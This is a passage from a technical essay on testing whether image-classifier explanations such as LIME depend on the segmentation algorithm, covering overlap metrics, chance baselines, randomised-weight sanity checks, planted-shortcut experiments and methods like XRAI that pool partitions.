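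Pearson's correlation has the opposite weakness. One very strong region can determine most of it, so two maps that share such a region may correlate well even if they agree on nothing else. Reporting it alongside the rank correlation takes little extra work. If Pearson's correlation is high and the rank correlation is low, the maps probably agree on the main region and differ in the background.

A correlation between explanations is also hard to interpret without knowing which units they score. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) compared explanation methods on photographs. LIME and a Shapley approximation, which used the same segments, had a rank correlation of 0.90, while two gradient methods, which score each pixel separately, had a correlation of 0.001. They suggest that disagreement may depend on how finely the picture is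 divided, but the methods differed as well as the units, so the comparison can't separate their effects.

### Overlap of the top regions

People mostly look at the highlighted part of an explanation. Of the 25 data scientists whom Krishna and colleagues interviewed, 21 described the set of top features as the most critical piece of information. The corresponding measure for pictures takes the same share of pixels from each map, such as the top 20%, and asks how much the two regions A and B have in common:

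overlap share = |A ∩ B| / |A|

IoU = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

Intersection over union (IoU) is the same as the Jaccard coefficient. For regions of equal size, IoU = overlap share / (2 − overlap share), so regions that share half their pixels have an IoU of only 0.33. If the last segment doesn't fit within the 20%, a random part of it can fill the remaining space.

The two regions must have equal areas because a difference in area limits their IoU. If one covers 5% of the image and the other 20%, their IoU can't exceed 0.05/0.20 = 0.25, even if the smaller region lies entirely inside the larger one.

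The areas also determine how much overlap to expect by chance. Two unrelated random masks that cover shares *p* and *q* of the picture have in common about *pq* of it, so their IoU is about

pq / (p + q − pq).

| Area of each region | Chance overlap share | Chance IoU |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| 10% | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| 20% | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.33 |

Somani and Prasad found in *Rethinking Explainer Trust* that the IoU between Grad-CAM and LIME was often below 0.4 on photographs from PASCAL VOC. An IoU of 0.4 would be far above chance for regions that cover a tenth of the picture, but hardly better than chance for regions that cover half of it.

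Subtracting the overlap expected by chance makes it easier to compare results for regions of different sizes. If two regions each cover a fraction *q* of the image, their corrected overlap is (overlap share − q)/(1 − q), which is 0 at chance and 1 for identical regions. In Re Depaolini and Hasson's study, the IoU between Grad-CAM maps from repeated training of EfficientNetB3 rose from 0.46 for the top 5% of pixels to 0.61 for the top 25%. The corrected overlap rises only from about 0.61 to 0.68, so more than half of the apparent improvement comes from the larger area.

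Random masks are too easy a baseline, though, because photographers tend to put the subject in the middle, so highlights from two unrelated photographs may overlap more than random masks do. A stricter baseline, also a proposal, would compare one segmenter's map with the other segmenter's map of a different photograph. *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* (2022) uses a simpler control, a map of random pixel values drawn once for each image. For segment-based maps, the natural equivalent is to shuffle the coefficients among the segments.

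The IoU expected by chance can also differ between stability and agreement. Suppose a segmenter makes five equal segments and LIME ranks them at random. The top 20% is the same segment in one of every five pairs of runs on average, so the average IoU between runs is 0.20. The average IoU with the top 20% from an unrelated fine partition, also ranked at random, would be about 0.11. The segmenter would seem to matter even though both rankings are random. The average overlap share is 0.20 in both cases, so it is the better measure for this test.

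### The gap between stability and agreement

The proposed test statistic for overlap is the average stability of the two segmenters minus their agreement. Let p_s(u) be the probability that a run with segmenter *s* puts pixel *u* in the top region, and let *k* be the number of pixels in that region. If the runs are independent, the expected gap is

Σ ( p_s(u) − p_t(u) )² / 2k,

summed over all pixels. The gap is zero when both segmenters highlight every pixel equally often, and positive otherwise.

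A positive gap can still come from noise if one segmenter gives noisier explanations than the other. For example, explanations from a coarse segmenter might highlight the guitar's neck in every run, while those from a finer one highlight it in most runs and scattered patches in the rest. With unlimited queries, both might highlight the neck every time. Repeating the test with four times as many queries would show whether the gap shrinks towards zero. Telnoff and colleagues varied the number of altered copies from 100 to 8,000 and found that consistency rose as the number increased, but more slowly for partitions with many segments.

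A fixed threshold can't replace the comparison with repeated runs. *CASE* (2025), which presents a saliency method, compares the maps for a classifier's two most likely classes and tests whether the median overlap of their top 5% of pixels is below 50%. A 50% overlap between segmenters' maps would be low if repeated runs overlap by 90%, but unremarkable if repeated runs also overlap by 50%.

### Attribution inside a fixed region

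Sometimes the question is whether both explanations point to one particular thing, such as the printed code on a scanned page. For a fixed region R, the share of positive attribution inside it is

M(R) = Σ max(βᵢ, 0) × |Sᵢ ∩ R| / |Sᵢ| ÷ Σ max(βᵢ, 0).

If a map spreads its weight evenly over the image, R's share equals the fraction of the image it covers. The share excludes negative coefficients because they could cancel positive ones in the total and push the share above 1 or make it meaningless.

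A low share does not prove that a segmenter led LIME to the wrong place. If LIME gives all the attribution to the segment containing the printed code from the earlier example, the code's share is 100% when it has its own segment but only 2% when it is part of a large one. Two maps can also have the same share in R but concentrate it in opposite halves, so this measure can't replace overlap.

The region should come from a person, as in Schallner and colleagues' study of malaria, or from a known edit to the picture, rather than from any segmenter in the comparison. Somani and Prasad use SAM 2's masks as a stand-in for the true outline of an object. They measure coverage, the share of the mask that the explanation includes, and spill, the share of the explanation outside the mask. Using SAM 2's masks as the reference in a comparison of segmenters would favour SAM 2.

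### Settings of one segmenter

A difference between one configuration of SAM and one of SLIC may be weak evidence about the two methods in general. Knab and colleagues prompted SAM with 32 points per side, or 1,024 points in total. Using 16 per side would give 256 points and could miss small objects. They also report that a lower threshold for discarding unstable masks can improve SAM's results. SLIC's segments depend on the requested number of segments and on compactness.

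The proposed test therefore includes at least two settings of each segmenter and measures how well the resulting explanations agree. If the explanation from SLIC with 50 segments agrees no better with the one from SLIC with 100 segments than with the one from SAM, the explanation depends on the partition, but there is no evidence that the choice between SLIC and SAM matters in itself. One SLIC setting should produce about as many segments as SAM, so that at least one comparison changes the boundaries but keeps the number of segments similar.

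Segmenters often produce a different number of segments than requested. *Interpreting anomaly detection of SDSS spectra* (2025) applies LIME to spectra of galaxies and other objects in the sky. Given an upper limit of 111 segments, SLIC produced 54, and given a limit of 943, it produced 1,058. A report should give the number of segments that each segmenter produced and the spread of their areas.

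### A transfer test for counterfactuals

Removal counterfactuals need different measurements because the search for one may fail, and because two correct counterfactuals may share no pixels. The proposed test has three parts.

The first measure is how often each segmenter leads to a class change within the query budget. Comparing two segmenters takes four counts: the pictures on which both succeed, only the first does, only the second does, and neither does. Keeping only the pictures on which both succeed would hide one of the most important differences. For example, if SAM returns a whole picture as one segment, the search may find nothing useful with SAM but find a small patch with SLIC.

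Next, one can measure how often the two searches lead to the same new class on pictures where both succeed. High agreement can be misleading here too. If a classifier labels nearly black pictures "common mole", many large black patches will change its prediction to "common mole" wherever they are. Covering random regions of the same size would show how often this happens.

The last part tests whether a pixel set found with one segmenter still changes the predicted class without that segmenter. The researcher covers those pixels with the common fill and queries the classifier again. If the original search used the same fill and the fill doesn't depend on the partition, the class must change again, so a failure points to an error in the software. If the search used each segment's mean colour, a failure means that the counterfactual depended on that fill.

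Next, the researcher rounds the set to the other segmenter's boundaries by covering each of that segmenter's segments that lies more than half inside the set, then queries the classifier once more. If the class no longer changes, the other segmenter's boundaries may be too coarse or in the wrong place to express this counterfactual. The rounded set's area also matters, because covering a much larger area could change the class for other reasons.

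The original set can then be shrunk on the common refinement:

1. Cut the set into the pieces of the common refinement.
2. Uncover one piece and query the classifier.
3. Leave the piece uncovered if the changed class persists, and cover it again if the original class returns.
4. Repeat until no single piece can be uncovered.

For a set of 20 pieces, the search needs at most 210 queries if it starts again after every success. The resulting set can sometimes be reduced further, because uncovering two pieces together might preserve the class change even when uncovering either one alone does not. For small sets, checking every subset would settle this. The order of the pieces can affect the result, so both segmenters need the same ordering rule or several random orders.

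In the four-cell picture, the counterfactuals {a,d} and {b,c} shrink to {a} and {b}, so half of each set was padding added by the segmenter. The shrunken sets still don't overlap. If they had shrunk to the same cell, the two explanations would have contained the same evidence with different surroundings. One can distinguish these cases by measuring the share of each set that remains and the overlap between the shrunken sets.

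SEDC is deterministic, so it needs only one run per partition, but LIME and random searches such as MOXIE's need several runs with different seeds.

### Intervals and a worked result

A modest experiment could use 100 pictures, two settings each of SAM and SLIC, ten seeds and 1,000 queries per run. The total would be 4 million queries, which would take a little over an hour at 1,000 queries per second.

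The pictures are the independent observations. The 50,176 pixels within a picture are not independent of one another, and neither are the 45 pairs of runs, since each run appears in nine pairs. To calculate a bootstrap interval, a program draws 100 pictures at random from the original 100, allowing repeats, and keeps all the runs for each picture together. It then recalculates the average gap. After 2,000 repetitions, the middle 95% of the results form the interval. For ρ, the program should average stability and agreement over the pictures before dividing, because the ratio for a single picture can be very large when its stability is close to zero.

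Suppose the experiment gave these overlap shares for the top 20% of pixels. The numbers are invented.

| Comparison | Average overlap share |
|---|---|
| SAM, different seeds | 0.88 |
| SLIC, different seeds | 0.74 |
| SAM, 16 and 32 points per side | 0.72 |
| SLIC, 50 and 100 segments | 0.62 |
| SAM and SLIC | 0.50 |
| SAM and SLIC, different pictures | 0.27 |

The average seed stability is 0.81, so the gap between stability and agreement is 0.31. If the gap has a standard deviation of 0.25 across pictures, the bootstrap interval will be about 0.26 to 0.36, which excludes zero. The explanations therefore depend on the segmentation at this query budget.

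Changing only the settings lowers the average overlap to 0.67, which accounts for 0.14 of the gap. The remaining 0.17 is the extra effect of switching between SAM and SLIC. With a standard deviation of 0.30, the interval for this extra effect would be about 0.11 to 0.23. In this example, a researcher who compared one version of each segmenter would attribute the whole 0.31 to the choice of method, although changing one setting produces nearly half of it.

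If the seed stabilities had been 0.52 for SAM and 0.48 for SLIC, the same agreement of 0.50 would not have been evidence of dependence. The results should include the spread across images as well as the mean, because a mean overlap of 0.50 could occur if every pair of explanations shares half its pixels, or if half of the pairs are identical and the others have nothing in common.

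## How can the classifier's behaviour be separated from the segmenter's artefacts?

Low agreement between explanations made with two segmenters shows that the explanation depends on the segmenter, but not which of the two describes the classifier. High agreement doesn't show that either explanation does, because both segmenters may tend to pick out the same large, central objects. To isolate the classifier's effect, researchers have to change the classifier while keeping the segmenter the same, or explain a classifier whose behaviour they already know.

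### A classifier that has learned nothing

The most drastic change is to erase everything the classifier has learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, did this to test methods that score every pixel. They replaced a trained network's weights with random values, one block of layers at a time from the output back to the input, and compared each new map with the original. In another test, they trained a network on shuffled labels. It memorised more than 95% of them but did no better than chance on new pictures, so its maps should also differ from those of a properly trained network.

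Maps from plain gradients and from Grad-CAM, which builds a coarse map from the network's last convolutional layer, changed in both tests. Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative gradients as it works back through the network, gave almost the same map however many layers were random. An edge detector, which uses no network, produced similar maps.

With integrated gradients, the outline of a bird stayed visible after several blocks of layers were randomised, and the ranking of pixels by absolute value stayed similar. But the correlation between the signed values dropped to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised. Someone who judged the maps by eye could have missed that the network could no longer recognise birds.

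Like the edge detector, a segmenter draws the same outlines whichever classifier LIME is explaining. If LIME uses the same partition to explain a trained and a random network, both heat maps consist of the same shapes, so they may look alike even if the coefficients are unrelated. Comparing the coefficients segment by segment is better, and it needs no conversion to pixels because the segments are the same.

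LIME will also usually highlight something for a random network. With 21 segments, at least one would pass DSEG-LIME's threshold of 1.5 standard deviations in about 77% of pictures even if the coefficients were normally distributed noise. The coefficients would probably be tiny, because an untrained network with 1,000 classes typically gives each class a probability near 0.001, but a heat map hides how small they are if its colours are scaled to its largest value.

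A useful extension would be to explain several random networks with the same partition, although this is a proposal and not an established test. If their coefficients agree more than chance would produce, the agreement can't come from anything the networks learned, but it may come from the network's design, the fill or the segments. For instance, large segments could rank high only because covering them changes more pixels. A trained classifier's explanation should differ clearly from this shared pattern.

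Region-based explanations can pass a randomised-weights test. *Fast Hierarchical Games for Image Explanations* (2021) presents a method that estimates Shapley values by splitting an image into smaller and smaller regions. Its maps degraded when the network's weights were random, but the same happened to every other method in the comparison, so the test gave no reason to prefer one of them.

*Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that the test's result also depends on how the random weights are drawn. The paper suggests that random weights make a network's output less smooth, which adds noise to its gradients. A map might then change because of this noise rather than because it had reflected what the network had learned.

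Passing the test shows only that the explanation doesn't come entirely from the picture, the fill and the segmenter. In the four-cell picture from earlier, a partition that joined the bare wall d to cell a gave their shared segment a Shapley value of 0.3. Giving the classifier random weights would erase that value, so the explanation would pass, even though the wall was coloured only because the segmenter had joined it to a.

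### DSEG-LIME's count of changed predictions

Knab and colleagues included a randomised-weights check in their comparison of segmenters. They changed parameters of the classifier at random, fed the explanation back in, and counted the pictures for which the prediction differed. These are the counts out of 100 with ordinary LIME:

| Classifier | SAM | SLIC | Quickshift | Felzenszwalb | Watershed |
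|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNetB4 | 74 | 68 | 70 | 69 | 67 |
| ResNet-101 | 85 | 85 | 92 | 91 | 81 |
| ViT | 84 | 87 | 89 | 88 | 86 |
| ConvNeXt | 92 | 81 | 79 | 82 | 83 |

From the results for EfficientNetB4 and a similar check with shuffled predictions, the paper concludes that the bias of a segmentation algorithm does not inherently affect any model. That is true but irrelevant here, since the segmenter doesn't change the classifier. It can bias the explanation, but the count doesn't compare explanations.

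A faulty program that ignored the classifier and always highlighted the largest segment would highlight the same region before and after the weights changed. But the damaged classifier would probably give that region a different label, so the image would count as a success. A classifier that picked one of 1,000 classes at random would produce a count close to 100 with any explanation. The actual counts are lower, presumably because the check left much of each network intact.

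The differences between segmenters are hard to interpret too. For EfficientNetB4, SAM leads Watershed by 7 pictures, which is only about 1.1 standard errors if we treat the two results as independent. SAM has the highest count for EfficientNetB4 and ConvNeXt but the lowest for ViT. On the smaller set of 50 pictures, the counts were 38 for SAM 2, 32 for DETR and 30 for SLIC. Even if all five segmenters had identical counts, each could still distort the explanation in a different way.

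A more informative version would need little extra work. For each segmenter, it would report the correlation between LIME's coefficients for the intact and randomised classifiers and, for comparison, the correlation between its coefficients from two runs on the intact classifier.

### Two classifiers and two segmenters

Randomising the weights removes everything the classifier has learned, so it is less informative than changing one known thing. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) took a step in this direction after finding that the outcome of the original test depends on the data. It put two objects in each picture, such as a digit and a shape, and trained one network to recognise the digit and another to recognise the shape. The two networks therefore have different correct explanations for the same picture. Guided Backpropagation and plain gradients both passed this version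 of the test.

A planted shortcut works in a similar way. A researcher adds a small coloured mark to some of the training pictures. The mark appears almost only on one class in the shortcut-trained classifier's data, where it predicts the label, but equally often on every class in the clean classifier's data, where it doesn't. A classifier trained without the mark would be a worse control, because it might respond to the mark only because it is new.

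The researcher then uses two segmenters to explain both classifiers' predictions for the same marked test pictures. The invented numbers below show the average share of positive attribution that falls inside the mark.

| | First segmenter | Second segmenter |
|---|---|---|
| Clean classifier | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Shortcut-trained classifier | 0.45 | 0.15 |
| Effect of the classifier | 0.40 | 0.05 |

When the classifier relies on the mark, the share rises by 0.40 with the first segmenter but by only 0.05 with the second, so an explanation that uses the second barely reveals the shortcut. Someone who used only the second segmenter might well conclude that the shortcut-trained classifier was fine.

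Statisticians would describe this table with two main effects and an interaction. The main effect of the classifier is its average effect over the segmenters, (0.40 + 0.05)/2 = 0.225. The main effect of the segmenter is the average change from the first to the second, (0.05 − 0.30)/2 = −0.125. The interaction is the difference between the classifier's two effects:

(0.45 − 0.05) − (0.15 − 0.10) = 0.35.

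The averages are misleading here. An average classifier effect of 0.225 suggests that explanations detect the shortcut moderately well, which isn't true for either segmenter. The interaction is the relevant number because it measures how much the classifier's effect on the explanation depends on the segmenter.

A segmenter can also shift every explanation by the same amount. If the second column had been 0.15 and 0.55, both classifiers' shares would be 0.10 higher than with the first segmenter, and the interaction would be zero. The heat maps would differ, but comparing the two classifiers would reveal the shortcut equally clearly with either segmenter.

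A small classifier effect can also come from how the share is calculated, as with the printed code inside a large segment. If the mark fills 15% of its segment, the second segmenter's 0.15 would mean the segment received all the positive attribution. The clean classifier's 0.10 would mean the same segment already received two thirds of the positive attribution, because of real evidence next to the mark. Recording the rank and coefficient of the segment containing the mark would help distinguish this case from one where LIME failed to highlight the mark.

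Stamping a mark on a picture can move the segment boundaries around it, so the researcher has to run the segmenter on the marked version and use the resulting partition for both classifiers. Each classifier should be trained several times, since a difference between one clean and one shortcut-trained network might be an accident of training. To confirm the shortcut, the researcher should also erase the mark and check that only the shortcut-trained classifier's score changes much.

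A large effect shows that the segmenter does not hide this mark, but it may still hide others. A faint texture is harder to isolate than a bright square with sharp edges, and DSEG-LIME would discard the mask of any mark smaller than 500 pixels. The marks should therefore vary in size, contrast and position.

### Published tests with planted or known features

No published study appears to have tested each of two such classifiers with each of two segmenters that divide the picture before attribution. The closest is *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (2025), in which Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues trained networks to recognise blond hair using 10,000 photographs of faces. All but 50 of the photographs showed either blond women or men with other hair colours. The researchers also trained a network for the same task on more balanced data, and another to predict gender.

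They divided each network's Grad-CAM maps into regions, ranked the regions by average value, and took each region's median rank over the test pictures. They then computed a partial correlation, which measures how closely the biased network's ranking follows the gender network's after accounting for the balanced network's ranking. A high value suggests that the biased network uses gender instead of hair.

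| Pictures and network | Two grids | Two sets of superpixels |
|---|---|---|
| Faces, ResNet50 | 0.96, 0.96 | 0.97, 0.96 |
| Faces, InceptionV3 | 0.85, 0.85 | 0.86, 0.85 |
| Chest X-rays, ResNet50 | 0.90, 0.91 | 0.91, 0.92 |
| Chest X-rays, InceptionV3 | 0.76, 0.79 | 0.80, 0.79 |

In Achara and colleagues' experiments, changing the partition moved the result by at most 0.04, while changing the network moved it by 0.11 to 0.14. This is reassuring for their method but is little evidence about LIME with SAM, because they applied the partition to finished maps, so it never affected which pictures the network received. For ResNet50, a Grad-CAM map of a 224 by 224 picture also has only 7 × 7 values before the program enlarges it, so it contains little detail that could make results differ between fine partitions. Their superpixels also followed the average edges of the whole test set, so every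 picture had the same regions.

They also varied the strength of the shortcut, which is a better test than comparing a single pair of classifiers. As they raised the number of exceptions in the training data from 50 to 4,000, the partial correlation fell below zero for faces and towards zero for X-rays. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) similarly planted a patch in a share of the training pictures in CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. As that share grew, the networks mistook more ships with the patch for dogs, and more of the top 10% of pixels in the explanation fell inside the patch.

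Tokas, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *Hide and Seek*, planted a block of colour in pictures, using a different colour for each class. They trained a classifier at each of eleven levels, from no pictures containing the block to all of them. As the classifiers come to rely on the block, attributions to real concepts such as smiling should shrink. The paper's method hides the part of a picture that matches a concept and measures the change in score. Its average attribution followed the classifiers' growing reliance on the block with a correlation of 0.85 for faces and 0.82 for everyday scenes. The correlations were 0.27 and −0.42 for TCAV, an older method that looks for concepts inside the network.

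This shows that the method's attributions respond to what the classifier learned. But Tokas and colleagues measured only the attributions to real concepts, not the attribution to the block, so a method could do well on this test without revealing the shortcut to an analyst.

*Which Modality Decides?* (2026) explains classifiers that take a picture and a text together, and measured how well the highlighted region matched a planted marker. The IoU was 0.97 for handwritten digits and 0.84 for medical images from the OpenI collection. The best competing method scored 0.56 on the digits but only 0.15 on OpenI, so a method that locates one planted marker may not locate another.

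The marker also raised the picture's average share of attribution, from 39.6% to 74.9% for the digits. With an alarm threshold of 0.10, the method flagged every picture shortcut and 73.8% of the text shortcuts, with no false alarms. A comparison of segmenters needs to report both detections and false alarms, because a segmenter that highlighted the corner of every picture would find every corner mark but couldn't distinguish marked pictures from unmarked ones.

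### Segments that ignore the picture

A plain grid or a set of Voronoi cells, with about as many segments as SAM produces, can replace one segmenter in the crossed design. If the classifier effect is as large with the grid as with SAM, SAM's object outlines did not help find the planted feature.

SAM's segments vary in size much more than the cells of a grid, so a closer control would use SAM's own masks in the wrong place. One could shift the whole partition sideways by half the picture's width, wrapping it around at the edge, or use SAM's partition of another photograph. The number of segments and most of their sizes and shapes stay the same, but the boundaries no longer follow anything in the picture. Nobody seems to have tried this with LIME.

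Achara and colleagues used displaced maps as a control when they tried to repair their biased networks by reducing the weight of regions linked to gender and changing the weight of regions linked to hair. For ResNet50 on faces, the repair raised accuracy for the worst-served group from 20.8% to 74.8%. When they moved each value at least half a map away from its original place, that group's accuracy averaged 21.1%, so the position of the regions clearly mattered. The evidence is weaker for InceptionV3, whose accuracy for the worst-served group was 17.2% before the repair, 38.0% after it and 27.1% with displaced values. On X-rays, the repair helped ResNet50 slightly and did not help InceptionV3.

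Their significance test instead shuffled the regions one by one, 10,000 times. This is a weaker control because neighbouring regions in a Grad-CAM map tend to have similar values. Shuffling breaks up these smooth patches, so two smooth but unrelated maps can look significantly similar. Sliding the whole map keeps most of the patches together.

Another control measures how much of an explanation can be predicted without the classifier. In *Spatially Grounded Concept-Based Image Classification*, Eisenberg, Rozner and colleagues (2025) built a classifier that scores regions cut out by SAM and adds up the scores. On 3,000 pictures of birds, they compared its ranking of the regions with rankings that ignore what the regions contain. They removed regions by setting the network's internal features for those regions to zero. The last column gives the share of pictures that kept their original label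 when only the top-ranked region was left.

| Ranking of the regions | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) | Label kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| The classifier's own | 0.444 | 0.670 | 90.5% |
| Largest region first | 0.475 | 0.657 | 84.8% |
| Random, with areas matched | 0.497 | 0.647 | 83.3% |
| Random | 0.555 | 0.620 | 68.2% |

Ranking the regions by size alone achieves about three quarters of the explanation method's improvement over a random ranking on all three measures. On deletion, ranking by size improves on random by 0.080, compared with 0.111 for the explanation method. A study that compared its explanations only with random ones would credit the method with the whole improvement, even though counting pixels can achieve most of it.

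Size isn't necessarily an artefact, though. In a photograph of a bird, the bird is often the largest and most central region, and a good classifier should rely on it. If size and position score highly, the explanation may therefore still be right, but the test can't separate a good explanation from a lucky guess.

With the crossed design, a researcher could get around this by fitting a simple model that predicts which segment LIME will rank first from each segment's area, its distance from the centre and whether it touches the border. The researcher would train the model on some pictures and test it on others. With 21 segments, guessing would be right about 5% of the time. Suppose the model were right 60% of the time for the clean classifier. If it were also right 60% of the time for a classifier that relied on a small mark in a random corner, most of the explanations would have failed to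 respond to the mark. If its accuracy fell to 10%, the explanations would have shifted away from the large central object, as the classifier had.

### Removing the suspected region by hand

All of these tests rely on an explanation method to report what the classifier does. Covering the suspected region and querying the classifier again is more direct. A person outlines the region R without looking at any segmenter's boundaries, and the effect is

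effect(R) = f(picture) − f(picture with R filled),

where f is the classifier's score. As with the printed codes on scanned pages, the test needs more than one fill and an equally large control region elsewhere in the picture.

If covering the region lowers the score far more than covering the control region does, an explanation that gave the first region almost no attribution has missed something. A small drop is harder to interpret, because a classifier that can rely on either of two parts keeps its score when only one is covered. A small drop therefore shows that the score did not depend on this region alone, though the classifier may still be able to use it.

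A hand-drawn mask matters most when the result will be used as the ground truth for judging other methods. Tokas and colleagues used an existing set of annotated masks to hide features such as hair or glasses in pictures of faces. They compared the resulting changes in score with each method's attributions across 52 feature-class pairs. For ResNet-18, the rank correlation was 0.615 for their own method and 0.319 for TCAV.

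For everyday scenes, they had no such masks, so they used Grounded-SAM. Even at the best settings, the boxes from its text-driven detector had an average IoU of only 0.67 with boxes drawn by people. If a mask leaves out half of a dog, the "correct" effect of the dog will probably be too small. An explanation that used the same mask would contain the same error, and would therefore score better than one with an accurate outline.

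Eisenberg and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem in their classifier. If the segmenter misses an object or merges it with the background, the mistake affects every later step.

### Swapping one auxiliary model at a time

The result of removing a region directly still depends on what fills the hole. *Revealing the Gap in Human and VLM Scene Description* (Wen, Madinei and Eckstein, 2026) shows how to test this. The study covered 19 vision-language models, which describe a picture in words instead of choosing a label. For 307 photographs, GPT-4o listed the objects, SAM 3 outlined them and the image generator Nano Banana 2 removed them one at a time, producing 1,306 edited pictures. An object counted as important if a model's description changed a lot without it.

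Wen and colleagues gave the same task to 227 people. Two groups of people agreed on the most important object in 73% of the photographs, while the models agreed with people in only 57 to 65%. An object's importance also depended more on its size for models than for people. A generator might leave traces that affect models and people differently, so the researchers removed the same objects again with MAT, an older inpainting network with a quite different design, and repeated the evaluation of all 19 models. The gap in agreement and the models' greater sensitivity to size both remained.

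They also checked whether Nano Banana 2 had altered the picture outside the masks, for example by removing a television's glow from the wall along with the television. These changes were only weakly related to the size of the removed object (correlation −0.17). Replacing the program that compares the descriptions made little difference to the importance scores, which had rank correlations of 0.93 to 0.98 between any two of the three programs.

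This is good evidence that the main findings don't depend on one generator, but weaker evidence about individual pictures. Wen and colleagues compared overall results between the two generators and did not report how often the most important object stayed the same. The human descriptions apparently still came from the first set of edited pictures, so visible flaws in MAT's pictures could have added to the gap.

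They did not test the effect of changing the segmenter. Both generators used the same SAM 3 masks, processed in the same way. The program merged masks with the same label if they were less than 30 pixels apart, dropped any that covered more than 30% of the picture, and widened the rest. People checked that each object had disappeared, which would catch a mask that was much too small but might miss one that also covered a neighbouring object.

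This gap could affect the finding about size the most, because the mask's area was also used to measure the object's size. If SAM 3 merged a row of candles into one mask, the object would be larger and removing it would change more of the scene, which would strengthen the link between size and importance. Masking each candle separately would weaken that link. People described the same edited pictures, so the way objects were masked wouldn't by itself explain why models are more sensitive to size than people are, but it could change how large the difference is. Repeating the removals with hand-drawn masks on a sample of the photographs, with the same list of objects and the same generator, would measure this effect.

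## Can an explanation be made less dependent on one segmenter?

Several methods avoid relying on a single partition. Some combine many partitions, one starts with large regions and splits them as needed, and another replaces segments with blurred random masks. Researchers have mostly measured the average quality of these methods' explanations, which can improve even if the explanations still change with the segmenter.

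### Several partitions in one pool

Kapishnikov, Bolukbasi and colleagues (2019) designed XRAI to produce explanations that did not depend on one set of segmentation settings. It runs Felzenszwalb's algorithm six times, at scales from 50 to 1,200. It ignores segments smaller than 20 pixels and widens the others by 5 pixels, so that each includes both sides of its edges. It then pools the remaining segments, which overlap heavily.

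XRAI then ranks the segments with a pixel map made by integrated gradients. It uses both a black and a white starting picture, because a black one alone gives black pixels no attribution. The highlighted area M starts empty, and XRAI keeps adding the segment *s* with the highest

gain(s) = Σ A_u / |s \ M|,

where s \ M is the part of the segment outside M, and the sum adds up the attributions A_u of its pixels. The order in which segments join M is the ranking. The published results use a variant of this formula that includes the area already highlighted.

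Pooling can work better than averaging. Suppose the pixel map gives cells a, b, c and d from the earlier example the values 0.3, 0.3, 0.3 and 0, and the two partitions are {a,b}, {c}, {d} and {a,d}, {b,c}. Averaging the two segment maps gives 0.225, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.075, so the bare wall d still gets some credit. XRAI instead picks segments with an average of 0.3 from the pool until they cover a, b and c, then adds d last. One good partition in the pool is enough, but pooling can't help if every partition joins a to d. XRAI's six partitions all follow the same colour rule, so they are likely to miss many of the same boundaries.

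Kapishnikov and colleagues scored the maps by sharpening a blurred picture region by region and tracking how much of the classifier's confidence returned. For ResNet-50, XRAI scored 0.749, Grad-CAM 0.760, and integrated gradients with the same two starting pictures 0.575. For Inception, the scores were 0.720, 0.703 and 0.601. XRAI therefore scored much higher than the pixel map it started from and about the same as Grad-CAM. The test measures the revealed content by compressed file size instead of area, which favours connected regions because scattered pixels are harder to compress.

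None of this shows that XRAI depends less on the segmenter. Kapishnikov and colleagues did not replace Felzenszwalb's algorithm with another or compare maps made from different sets of scales. These tests would take little compute, because the same pixel map could be reused with every segmenter.

XRAI can also lose detail. The segment for a printed code of 20 by 10 pixels triples in area when XRAI widens it by 5 pixels on each side. *Predicting and Explaining Mobile UI Tappability with Vision Modeling and Saliency Analysis* (2022), which applied XRAI to app screens, warns that regions may leave out details that a pixel map would show.

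Other methods segment the image at several scales before querying the classifier. *On the Black-box Explainability of Object Detection Models* (2024) describes one called MFPP, which randomly hides segments from these segmentations. Finer segments give more detailed maps but take more time.

### An average over settings found by search

*Evolved Explainable Classifications for Lymph Node Metastases* (Palatnik de Sousa, Vellasco and Costa da Silva, 2020) presents EvEx, which searches for good segmentation settings and averages the resulting explanations. EvEx also uses only Felzenszwalb's algorithm, and varies the algorithm's scale, initial blurring and minimum segment size. The search uses NSGA-II, which is also the evolutionary algorithm in MOXIE. For each combination of settings, it runs LIME with 200 altered copies of the image.

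EvEx looks for settings where LIME's linear model has a high R² and the top segment has a large coefficient and a small area. No combination of settings is best on all three, so the search returns a Pareto front of 37 combinations on average. The final heat map is the mean of the heat maps from these combinations.

These goals suit a classifier that relies on one compact patch. As in the shape-detector example, a segment gets a larger coefficient if it contains the whole patch, and the area goal discourages including extra area around it. But if the classifier needs two distant patches, the search may favour a huge segment that contains both.

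Palatnik de Sousa and colleagues ran EvEx with four random seeds on each of eight tissue images. In seven, the most strongly highlighted area was inside the tumour region that experts outlined. Where the average weight was at least 0.5, the standard deviation between seeds was at most about 30% of the mean. Each seed led to a different search, so this spread reflects some variation in the segment boundaries as well as LIME's sampling noise. But it does not measure agreement between segmenters, because every run used Felzenszwalb's algorithm.

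The method requires a great deal of computation. Explaining one 96-by-96-pixel image took 6 to 8 hours. With 80 combinations in each of up to 200 generations, a run could need about 3.2 million queries, compared with 1,000 for LIME's default settings.

### Errors that averaging can't remove

Averaging reduces the errors that differ between segmenters but not the ones they share. Suppose that each of *k* segmenters gives a map whose error has variance σ², and that the errors of any two maps have a correlation of ρ. The error of the average then has variance

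σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/k).

With six segmenters and a correlation of 0.6, the variance falls only to 0.67σ². Adding more segmenters of the same kind cannot bring it below 0.6σ².

The agreement between the maps would also be misleading. Their variance around their own average is only 0.4σ². Someone who assumed independent errors would divide this by six and estimate the average's variance as 0.067σ², a tenth of its true value.

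For example, DSEG-LIME's 500-pixel limit would merge a small printed code with its surroundings whether the masks came from SAM or SAM 2. Averaging the two explanations would still not separate the code from its surroundings, and their agreement could make the result look reliable. Adding a segmenter with a different weakness, such as one that draws boxes around text, would help more than adding another general-purpose model.

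### Splitting regions where it matters

*ShapBPT*, published at the AAAI conference in 2026, doesn't fix the size of the regions in advance. It first builds a binary partition tree, which starts with single pixels and repeatedly merges the two neighbouring regions with the smallest value of

(sum of squared colour ranges) × area × √perimeter,

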